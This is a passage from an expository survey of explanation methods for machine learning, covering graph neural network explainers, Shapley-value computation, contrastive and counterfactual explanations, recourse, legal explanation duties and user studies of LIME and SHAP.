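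Weakening edges instead of deleting them causes similar problems. Many explainers give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights until a small set of edges preserves the prediction. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, trained a GCN on BA2Motifs, where every edge is either present or absent. When they changed the edge weights, accuracy stayed high only if all the weights were close to 1. In one example, they gave the edges of the house or ring a weight of 0.9 and all other edges 0.3. The network misclassified the graph even though the edges with the higher weight were exactly those that define the class.

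Their remedy is to explain a surrogate network that can handle weighted edges:

1. Use an ordinary explainer to select a fairly large set of important edges in each training graph.
2. Give those edges random weights from a high range, and the other edges random weights from a low range.
3. Train the surrogate on both the original and the weighted graphs.
4. Explain the surrogate, select a smaller set of edges and repeat, usually no more than three times.

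Chen, Ni and colleagues prove that the surrogate and the original network have the same explanation if both are nearly as accurate as possible and the task has only one valid explanation. The second condition excludes much of the difficulty, because equally accurate models can rely on different features when those features are correlated. The training may also make the surrogate rely on whichever edges the first explainer selected.

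Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, tested whether the problem comes from poor explanations or from masking itself. They used benchmarks in which the correct edges are known, masked all the other edges, and found that the network's internal representation of the graph still shifted. Masking multiplies an edge's messages by a number between 0 and 1, which removes information but also makes the messages smaller, so later layers receive unusually weak signals. For example, if the mask halves messages that carry 80% of the total squared size in the first layer, the total falls to 40% of its original value.

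The researchers propose mixing each message with a random one of the same size, so that the expected squared size stays constant. The table shows how much support the predicted class lost on two tasks about rings in molecules when they applied each perturbation using either the correct edges or randomly selected ones.

| Task and perturbation | Correct edges | Random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rings, masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
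| Counting rings, noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Largest ring, masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Largest ring, noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Luo and colleagues count the smaller losses under noise as an improvement, and noise does keep the network closer to its normal operation. But a test of explanations has to separate good ones from bad ones, so the gap between the two columns matters more, and noise doesn't widen it on either task. If random edges preserve the prediction almost as well as the explanation's edges do, preserving the prediction is no evidence that an explanation is correct.

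### Rankings that depend on the measure

Luo and colleagues also compared ten methods, none of them based on Shapley values, on eight molecular data sets with known correct edges. Their own method came first in 22 of 24 comparisons, but the order of the others depended heavily on the measure and the data:

- On a task about benzene rings, D4Explainer came first by recall, the share of correct edges it found. It came fourth by F1, which also penalises wrong edges.
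- On the Alkane data, GNNExplainer came first by F1 and sixth by recall.
- Saliency, which ranks edges by gradients, found 90% of the correct edges on the mutagenicity data and none on the Alkane data.

Papers define "fidelity" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it for the drop in predicted probability after the explanation is deleted, while Luo and colleagues use it for how well the explanation alone preserves the prediction. Agreement with known edges can't replace either measure, because the network may not use those edges.

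Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose a different measure in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that an explanation can have high fidelity without identifying what really determines the outcome. They therefore train a new network, penalising sensitivity to nodes outside the explanation, and test it on graphs unlike the training data, such as heavier molecules. An explainer's score is the percentage by which the new network's accuracy exceeds that of an ordinary network.

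In an experiment with 11,200 trained models, known correct explanations generally improved accuracy, by up to about 11% in the main results. On mutagenicity data, most of the eight tested explainers also helped, but less. On artificial graphs containing triangles, many explainers scored zero because the procedure reduces each explainer's output to its most common connected pattern, which was often three nodes in a row. That pattern occurs almost everywhere, so it marked every node as important and the penalty had no effect. The researchers report the highest score across the test sets for each split, which makes the gains look larger than they typically are.

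This measure concerns the data more than the model. If a network has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation will highlight the shortcut, and a new network trained to rely on it will probably do badly on unfamiliar graphs. The explainer would then get a low score even though it described the first network correctly.

### Exact Shapley values from limited reach

Cost is a separate objection to SHAP on graphs. GraphSHAP-IQ, the exact algorithm of Muschalik and colleagues, skips most coalitions because nodes too far apart for message passing to combine have no joint effect. For a network with $L$ layers, the algorithm works as follows:

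1. For each node, list the nodes at most $L$ edges away, including the node itself.
2. Run the network on every coalition that fits inside at least one of these lists, masking all other nodes.
3. Calculate each coalition's joint effect by subtracting the joint effects of all its smaller subsets from its output.
4. Divide each joint effect equally among the coalition's members, and add up each node's shares to get its Shapley value.

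When a coalition fits inside a list, all of its subsets do too, so the second step produces every output that the third step needs. Coalitions that don't fit inside any list have a joint effect of zero.

For a chain of 20 atoms, the number of coalitions falls from 1,048,576 to 76 for a network with one layer, 272 with two and 960 with three. The number does not fall for the nitro group in the earlier example, because all three of its atoms lie within one edge of the nitrogen. For a real mutagenic molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs of the network. Across eight chemical data sets, it reduced the number of runs by a factor of about ten thousand to a billion for networks with one layer, and about a hundred to a million for networks with three.

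The method is exact only for the raw outputs, not the probabilities, of networks with a linear readout. Muschalik and colleagues note that linear readouts are common and report that networks using them reached competitive accuracy on their benchmarks. But this requirement excludes networks that take the maximum over node states, as Zhang and colleagues' GCNs did on four of their six data sets.

Dense graphs are also a problem for GraphSHAP-IQ, because the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood. In Heidari and Rabusseau's tests, it took 13 seconds on a molecule whose largest neighbourhood had 13 atoms, and over 15 minutes on one whose largest neighbourhood had 17. Muschalik and colleagues offer an approximate version that ignores joint effects in groups larger than a chosen size.

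The joint effects also partly address the complaint about structure. In the molecule with 30 atoms, the largest contributions came from atoms of the nitro groups acting together, and the nitrogen alone contributed less. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the six ring carbons had the largest positive joint effect. A chemist can therefore see which connected atoms act together without any change to the Shapley weights.

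### A surrogate shaped like the graph

Heidari and Rabusseau's method, TN-SHAP-G, also uses the graph to save computation, but it does not require a particular kind of network. It fits a surrogate, called a *tensor network*, that predicts the value of any coalition. Each node in the graph has a small table of numbers. One dimension of the table records whether the node is present, and each of the others corresponds to an edge and is shared with the neighbour on that edge. Multiplying the tables together and summing over the shared dimensions gives the estimated value of a coalition. If each shared dimension has size 8, the surrogate for a chain of 20 atoms needs 2,336 numbers, compared with about a million coalition values.

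The researchers train the surrogate on a sample of coalitions, then calculate its Shapley values exactly with the formula

$$\phi_u=\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S_t\cup\{u\})-v(S_t)\bigr]\,dt,$$

where $S_t$ includes each of the other nodes independently with probability $t$. Suppose the payoff is 1 only when all three atoms of the nitro group are present. An atom then contributes 1 with probability $t^2$, and the integral gives 1/3, as before. In general the expectation is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$ for $n$ nodes, so its values at $n$ points determine the integral.

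On molecules of up to 20 atoms from two data sets, the estimates had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact Shapley values, and about 0.96 for pairwise interactions. Heidari and Rabusseau report that about 50 runs of the network were enough to exceed a similarity of 0.95 for single nodes, compared with 500 for permutation sampling.

Training the surrogate takes time, however, and GraphSHAP-IQ was faster for a single explanation on all 20 molecules in the main comparison. TN-SHAP-G became faster on most of them only when the researchers requested 50 explanations of the same molecule. This advantage is weak because a user could store GraphSHAP-IQ's joint effects and reuse them.

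TN-SHAP-G is more useful where GraphSHAP-IQ runs out of memory, which happened on all four large protein graphs in one test. For graphs of up to 620 nodes, Heidari and Rabusseau combine the nodes into 12 to 18 groups before fitting the surrogate. The surrogate explained over 80% of the variation in held-out coalition values, but no exact scores were available to check its explanations. The scores added up to the correct total, as any Shapley values computed from a surrogate will if the surrogate gives the correct values for the empty and full coalitions.

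The same approach can handle different games, such as masking absent atoms or deleting them. On 15 small molecules, the similarity between its estimates and the exact Shapley values was 0.9999 with masking and 0.989 with deletion. The drop was larger for pairwise interactions, from 0.991 to 0.886, because deleting atoms changes which messages can pass between the remaining ones.

There is much less evidence for Myerson values. Heidari and Rabusseau ran the method on 20 molecules but could compute exact Myerson values for only three, with 8, 13 and 14 atoms. The similarities to the exact values were 0.91, 0.996 and 0.99, with the lowest for the smallest molecule. These results show that the method can work for this game, but three molecules are too few to estimate how often it fails.

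### Ignored edge direction

Unlike chemical bonds, payments have a direction. Many GNNs need undirected graphs, so developers often convert a payment from A to B into an undirected link between A and B. Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, prove that this conversion can reduce, but never increase, the information that the best subgraph of a given size carries about the output.

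They also built artificial graphs in which the direction of some edges matters, and tested how well two explainers ranked the correct edges. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a correct edge ranks above an incorrect one. On one set of graphs, keeping the directions raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.793 to 0.914 and PGExplainer's from 0.778 to 0.905. It made little difference on four standard undirected benchmarks.

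Sun and colleagues did not test SHAP. They also retrained the GNN after each conversion, so part of the gain may come from the network having learned the task better. A faithful explanation cannot use edge directions that the network never received, so it would still mislead an investigator tracing stolen money. Changing the weights in the Shapley formula would not help, because the developer has to keep the directions when preparing the data.

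### Weights, cost or evaluation

The objection to the Shapley weights has the least experimental support. GStarX's advantage over SubgraphX nearly disappears when 20 molecules are excluded, and its larger advantage over GraphSVX may be due to GraphSVX's poor estimates of Shapley values. The objection that Shapley values take too much computation is sound for general-purpose sampling and for exact calculation on dense graphs. It is much weaker for small, sparse molecules, especially when the network has few layers and a linear readout.

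Evaluation problems are the best documented, but they affect nearly every method that perturbs a graph. They also affect SHAP's own calculations, because its coalition values come from masked or incomplete graphs.

GraphSHAP-IQ allows a more direct test of the weights. For a network with a linear readout, the joint effects it computes determine the value of every coalition, so researchers could compute Shapley, Myerson and HN values for small molecules from the same outputs. They could then check which scores best predict a measurable quantity on realistic molecules, such as how much the output changes when they replace one atom with a plausible substitute.

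## Whether an attribution answers the question a person asks

A score can describe a model correctly and still be useless to the person who receives it. Kumar and colleagues cite three reasons, taken from Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, why people demand explanations of automated decisions. One is respect, since many people feel it is wrong to decide something important about a person without telling them why. Another is that the person may want to know how to get a different result. The third is that an explanation lets people debate whether the model's rules are justified. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are not naturally suited to any of these purposes.

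### Why this rather than that

If an explanation is owed simply out of respect, it is hard to measure whether it succeeds. Kumar and colleagues therefore turn to research on what people accept as an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One main finding is that when people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened rather than something else, usually something they had expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*.

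The right answer depends on the foil, which is the alternative the person has in mind. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain that too.

People often leave the foil unstated. A rejected borrower may want to know why the lender didn't approve the loan, why it approved a colleague's but not theirs, or why it approved them last year but not this year. Miller cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who think some questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity. But they think people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens, such as a loan rejection.

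SHAP scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction (the completeness property), so they explain why the model gave this output rather than the average one. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no case with the average output. In the fever and cough model with independent symptoms, the scores explain why a patient got 90 rather than the average of 25, though no patient gets 25.

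The average prediction can also lead to the same decision as the prediction being explained. In the Lending Club example, the lender accepts only the best 15% of applications, so it would probably reject an applicant with the average risk of 0.14 too. Explaining why this borrower's risk is 0.28 instead of 0.14 therefore doesn't explain why the lender rejected them. Miller gives a similar example of a student who asks why they got only 50% on an exam. Hearing that most students scored around 50% won't satisfy them. The scores in a SHAP explanation of that mark would add up to zero, but the student still wants to know why they lost the other half of the marks.

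### Two mutations and a temperature

Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing credit among features can miss the cause people would name. Their example, which Miller takes from Lipton, concerns beetles that grow unusually long wings when they live at certain temperatures and have either of two mutations, $M_1$ or $M_2$. Asked why one beetle has long wings when another does not, people are said to prefer the temperature as the explanation, even if they know that the long-winged beetle has $M_1$. The temperature is necessary for long wings, but neither mutation is, because the other would be enough. They conclude that splitting credit between the temperature and the mutations is fundamentally at odds with how people explain.

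They don't calculate the scores, but that is easy. Suppose the model outputs 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, long wings grow only in warm conditions, and absent features take the values of a single comparison beetle.

| Beetle explained | Comparison beetle | Temperature | $M_1$ | $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm, both mutations | cool, no mutations | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| warm, $M_1$ only | cool, no mutations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
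| warm, both mutations | warm, no mutations | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| warm, $M_1$ only | cool, $M_1$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the temperature gets four times as much credit as either mutation, so SHAP does better than the argument suggests. The second row fits the objection better, because the temperature and $M_1$ get equal scores although people would supposedly name the temperature. But the tie makes sense, since this beetle would have had normal wings without $M_1$. The scores describe what made the difference for one beetle, while the preference for temperature reflects what all long-winged beetles have in common.

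In the last row, the comparison beetle has the same mutation but lived in the cool, and temperature is assigned all the credit. This comparison also meets Lipton's requirement that the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, so that their differences stand out. The example is therefore a stronger objection to a badly chosen foil than to the Shapley formula.

A good comparison can also exclude from an explanation the causes that people take for granted. Miller cites the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which people explain by the faulty seals rather than atmospheric oxygen, although both were needed. If the background data consist of other launches, oxygen is present in every record, so oxygen's interventional score is zero.

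### Choosing the comparison

Merrick and Taly make this choice explicit. They show that an interventional score is an average of scores from simpler games, each comparing the explained input with one reference record. Each game answers the question "why this output rather than that person's?", and the analyst can choose whose records to include.

Their example is a company that hires movers. The model recommends only men who are good at lifting. Among the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, the scores are:

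| Compared with | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| men who lift well | 0 | 0 |
| men who don't lift well | 0 | 1 |
| women who don't lift well | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The model treats its two inputs identically, but sex looks almost irrelevant in the last row because nine in ten applicants are men. A comparison with a woman who lifts well would reveal the most, because being male would then score 1, but the data contain no such woman. Averaging over a reference group can therefore hide discrimination, and so can comparing only with real applicants.

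Merrick and Taly's reply works well when someone knows which comparison the recipient wants. A lender could ask the borrower, or use recently accepted applicants as a sensible default. But Kumar and colleagues note that even a well-chosen comparison doesn't make the scores advice. The effect of replacing one of the borrower's values with an accepted applicant's is only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages.

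### Advice on what to change

A person who wants a different result needs *recourse*, advice on what they can change to get it. A high score is an unreliable guide to what to change, as the earlier example of $2-(x-1)^2$ showed. A *counterfactual explanation* answers more directly by describing a similar input that would have received a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give the example of telling applicants that they would have got the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher.

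The earlier borrower's five recently opened accounts add 0.02 each to the risk and together have a SHAP score of 0.06. If the predicted risk is 0.23 and the lender rejects anyone above 0.20, the counterfactual is that with two fewer accounts the risk would be 0.19 and the lender would approve the loan. The borrower can't work this out from the SHAP score without knowing the threshold and the effect of each account.

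Counterfactuals also have problems. The closest alternative depends on how one measures distance, and it may involve something nobody can change, such as being three years younger. Huang and Grote also cite Amir-Hossein Karimi and others, who object that counterfactuals often ignore how features affect each other. Someone who raises their income will probably also have more savings, so the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest to make.

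### Recourse against robustness

People also expect similar applicants to receive similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this can conflict with giving everyone useful advice. They treat an explanation as a vector with one number per feature. The explanation is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a person could get a good enough result by changing their features by at most a distance $\delta$, it points towards such a change. It is *robust* if it varies continuously with the person's features, so that a tiny change in them never makes the advice jump. Under mild conditions, for any measure of success that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

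A model that returns $x^2$ illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can change $x$ by at most 1. Moving left by 1 raises the output by $1-2x$, which is enough if $x$ is at most 0.25. Moving right by 1 raises it by $1+2x$, which is enough if $x$ is at least −0.25. Only moving left works for people below −0.25, so their explanation must be negative. Only moving right works for people above 0.25, so theirs must be positive. If the explanation varies continuously with $x$, it has to be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no direction from the explanation, even though moving by 1 either way would raise the output enough.

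Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse, so they can change abruptly between similar inputs. If a model with two features rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it, two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of the centre are nearest to opposite edges, and their explanations point in opposite directions. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over random changes to the input, always varies continuously, so it cannot always provide recourse. For $x^2$ it returns $2x$, which is zero at $x=0$ and therefore gives no direction for changing the input.

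Fokkema and colleagues also tested a model that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and LIME with its default image patches pointed towards a change that would help get it accepted. For another, none of the methods did, including SHAP and a version of LIME that treated the person and the background as two patches. Two pictures are too few to show how often this happens, but the failure is hard to excuse because the model is simple and the person's goal is clear.

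Unlike the earlier impossibility theorem about SHAP, this theorem doesn't rely on completeness, so it covers any method that returns a single direction. It need not trouble a borrower much, because if two similar borrowers receive different advice and both pieces of advice work, neither is worse off. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. They also suggest returning a set of options, so that the method doesn't have to switch abruptly from one to another. When the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted, the nearest counterfactual is unique and varies continuously. Logistic regression produces such a region, so a lender who uses it can avoid the conflict.

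### When the explainer has something to lose

Recourse presupposes that the decision was correct, but someone who thinks it was wrong needs grounds to challenge it, which the lender may prefer not to provide. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish *cooperative* settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most helpful explanation, from *adversarial* ones, where the provider benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest.

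The provider doesn't have to lie, because there are so many defensible explanations to choose from:

- On German credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for a person on whom they agreed.
- In an artificial example with two groups of people, using one group instead of the whole data set as the background moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

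Providers can also use explanations to deceive people. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real records but behave differently on the off-distribution inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations look fair.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner needs to query the model even to check that the explanations are related to it, and that an examiner who can do this no longer needs the explanations. The first point is convincing, but the second goes too far, since a model with many features has more combinations of inputs than anyone can try, and attributions may suggest where to look. But the examiner should compute the attributions independently, using background data that they choose themselves.

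Huang and Grote show why a person usually needs different counterfactuals for advice and for challenging a decision. Suppose a company would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he were white. The first fact helps him plan, but only the second gives him grounds to contest the decision. In general, recourse depends on features a person can change, while a discrimination claim usually depends on ones they can't. A company allowed to choose which counterfactual to disclose will disclose the one about experience.

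Disclosing one counterfactual for each protected feature isn't enough, because features can affect the result in combination. A Black woman might have received the same result if she had been a white woman or a Black man, but a different one if she had been a white man. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of protected features, so Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

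Even the right counterfactual may not settle the matter. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. To contest this, he would need to show that better test results would have got him an interview. He would also need to show that the disorder caused his low scores and had no bearing on the work. No calculation on the model's outputs can establish either claim about the disorder. Similarly, a high attribution score for postcode doesn't show whether a lender should be allowed to use postcodes.

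### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what could show that a decision was mistaken by the lender's own standards. Suppose LIME indicates that requesting a larger loan would have made approval more likely, which seems wrong to the borrower. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the borrower is right and LIME fits the model well, it only follows that the model's probability is wrong somewhere near the borrower's record. The decision itself may still be correct. Most models have errors somewhere, so this is weak grounds for overturning a decision.

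They propose three kinds of evidence that would be stronger:

1. The record contains a mistake, and correcting it would change the decision.
2. Other models that the lender could equally well have trained reach a different decision.
3. The borrower has relevant information that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating, for example, might have earlier drafts of the essay.

The second kind has a simple bound. If 70 of 100 equally justified models reject an applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong, whichever decision the applicant's features warrant. This is a good reason for a lender to review the decision, but it doesn't mean that a particular rejection has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the 30 models that approve may be the mistaken ones.

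A SHAP score could still help someone find a mistake in their record, such as when a borrower sees a large score for recently opened accounts but hasn't opened any. But a list of the values the lender used would reveal the same mistake, along with any in features with small scores. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that an applicant told only that they have "insufficient credit history" can't check whether that is accurate or how the lender treated similar people.

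### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that make certain fully automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 also gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Only Recital 71 explicitly mentions an explanation of the decision, and recitals are not binding in the way the articles are. None of these provisions names a method, although Merrick and Taly mention speculation that Shapley values might be the only method that complies with the GDPR.

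The EU's Court of Justice has since made the duty more specific. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it read "decision" broadly enough to include some credit scores. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency, it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is closer to a counterfactual than to an attribution.

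Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to their own data, a limited number of test queries and information about how much equally good models disagree. No court has confirmed all of this interpretation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

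In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the rejection. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts various methods of selecting these reasons and describes two for credit scoring systems. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed.

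For a scorecard that adds up points, these two methods rank the factors exactly as interventional SHAP scores would if the background data were either all applicants or those who only just passed. US lenders therefore have a legal basis for giving reasons that resemble SHAP scores, and can choose either group for the comparison. If the model contains interactions, however, no factor has points of its own to compare, and the lender has to choose a rule for dividing the score among the factors.

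## What happens when people use LIME and SHAP

Even when a lender calculates its reasons correctly and meets its legal duties, the applicant or loan officer may misread those reasons. Researchers who test explanations on people measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Trust* is how willing someone is to rely on a model. *Understanding* is how well they can read an explanation or predict what the model will do. *Decision accuracy* is how often they make the right decision with the model's help. An explanation that raises trust without improving decisions does harm when the model is wrong.

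### Early evidence of a benefit

In a test from the paper that introduced LIME, explanations led people to rightly distrust a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing only its predictions, and 3 still trusted it after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. However, the fault was one that anyone can recognise in a picture. The same students also answered both times, so a second look may account for some of the change.

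There is also evidence that Shapley scores can improve understanding. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) cites an experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which such explanations significantly improved people's predictions of a model's output. But people who can predict a model's output may still not know when it is wrong.

### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

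Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Five used the SHAP package and six used a GAM, a model that adds up one curve per feature.

The researchers had built faults into the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at 38, but only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt. Federal employees also appeared under several category names, which one participant noticed. With four faults of this kind and 11 participants, there were 44 chances to notice a fault. Participants did so 11 times, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence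 in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

One SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, found that the result agreed with the plot, and concluded "All's good!" The agreement showed only that the model had learned the pattern in the data, not that the pattern was real. In such a case, the SHAP scores can be entirely faithful to the model while the user infers too much from them.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same model and tools. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they thought the explanations were, how ready they thought the model was for deployment, or how many of them voiced suspicions. Across both groups, about two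 thirds leaned towards deploying the model.

The survey also asked what the axes of the plots meant. Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis for a single prediction, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half did not understand the plot at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, all of whom had access to a tutorial.

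GAM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. This favours the GAM package but doesn't isolate the effect of Shapley values, because the two groups saw different plots of different models. The study had no group without an explanation tool, so it can't show whether SHAP made people worse at finding faults, only that having the tool didn't ensure they found them. People with more machine learning experience gave lower deployment ratings, as did those who read the plots more accurately.

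Kaur (2024) and co-authors later pointed to several studies, of practitioners and of lay users, in which people misused and over-trusted such tools.

### Judging whether a prediction is correct

Banks use models to flag possibly fraudulent transactions, and an employee then decides whether each alert is genuine. Weerts and colleagues tested whether SHAP helps with this kind of decision, using simpler tasks that students could do.

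In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates saw ten people whom a random forest had classified as earning over $50,000 a year. For each person, the students saw five features and the model's confidence, and judged whether the classification was right. They then saw the same person with exact SHAP scores and could change their answer. Accuracy was 59% without the scores and 61% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points.

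This is good evidence that SHAP added little to that task, but SHAP had few chances to help. There were only five features, so students could consider them all without being told which mattered. Students who had already committed to an answer may also have been reluctant to change it. Because everyone judged the same ten people, the result may not hold for other kinds of alerts.

The students also reported about the same mental effort with SHAP (4.8 on a nine-point scale) as without it (4.7). That comparison is less convincing. The researchers left out two of the five SHAP tasks because students had found them significantly easier than the others, and leaving them out raises the average effort for SHAP.

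The second experiment addressed some of these problems. The participants were 57 people, mainly graduate students in computer science or data science, and the model used 13 features to predict whether a pupil would pass mathematics. Each participant judged some pupils with SHAP scores and others without. Again, Weerts and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy or mental effort. But the accuracy estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that ranged from SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6. If people are right 60% of the time without SHAP, they could be right anywhere from about 42% to 80% of the time with it, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

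SHAP did change what people paid attention to. For one pupil, the number of absences had a large SHAP score. Two of the 20 participants who judged this pupil without SHAP mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw the scores. The researchers found effects like this for five of the 14 pupils. An explanation can therefore influence a decision without making it more accurate. This matters for a bank that treats human review as a safeguard, because the reviewer's written reasons may partly repeat the explanation.

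A faithful explanation may not help here because SHAP scores describe how the model reached its output, while the reviewer has to decide whether the output is true. The scores help only if the reviewer has information the model lacks, such as that a feature it relied on is misleading in this case. Some students reasoned this way. One group saw from the scores that a capital gain had lowered the model's confidence, which made no sense to them, so they raised their estimate of the person's income.

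### When the explanation is exact

LIME and SHAP can misstate what a model does, so people might do better with a model they can read directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea through four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The model was a linear regression that predicted New York apartment prices, and the experiments did not use LIME or SHAP. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. Some saw a version with two features and others a version with eight. The predictions were the same, so only the presentation differed.

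| Outcome | Result in the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | best with two features and visible coefficients |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | no significant difference between the simplest visible model and the eight-feature hidden one |
| Correcting a large error on one unusual apartment | worse with visible coefficients |

The unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see this coefficient had the information they needed to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who could not see it. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

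The later experiments suggest that the extra information distracted people. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference between visible and hidden models essentially disappeared.

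The problem in these findings occurs even with a linear model's coefficients, which involve no approximation, so better estimates of Shapley values would not remove it from SHAP. The findings also complicate Rudin's advice to replace opaque models with readable ones. An expert can check a readable model's logic in advance, but a busy user may still miss a bad prediction. A warning that an application is unlike the training data may help a loan officer more than another list of scores. It may also help to ask the officer for a judgment before showing the model's.

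The participants were members of the public with no stake in the price, and the clearest harm appeared on one invented apartment. The experiments are therefore better evidence that transparency can hinder people than that it usually does. The model itself helped on ordinary apartments, where people with any version of it were more accurate than people without it. They would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

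### Two explanations of one prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them accepted that LIME and SHAP produce numbers on different scales. They used "disagreement" to mean a different set of top features, a different order or opposite signs.

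Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both rankings. Suppose one method ranks a borrower's features as recent accounts, income and address, and another as income, recent accounts and address. For $k=3$, feature agreement is 1, but rank agreement is 1/3.

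The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement, because KernelSHAP used all 128 coalitions of features and the researchers gave the other methods enough samples for their results to settle.

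The size of the disagreement depends heavily on the data and the measure:

- **Tables.** Feature agreement was relatively high on the COMPAS data, but the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71. A high value there is weak evidence that the methods agree.
- **Text.** For a network that classified news, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.
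- **Images.** LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches of an image. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

A SHAP score and a slope measure different things and can correctly have opposite signs, so disagreement between the two methods doesn't mean that either has failed. Agreement also doesn't prove that the methods are accurate. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as one would expect, because both measure slopes near the input.

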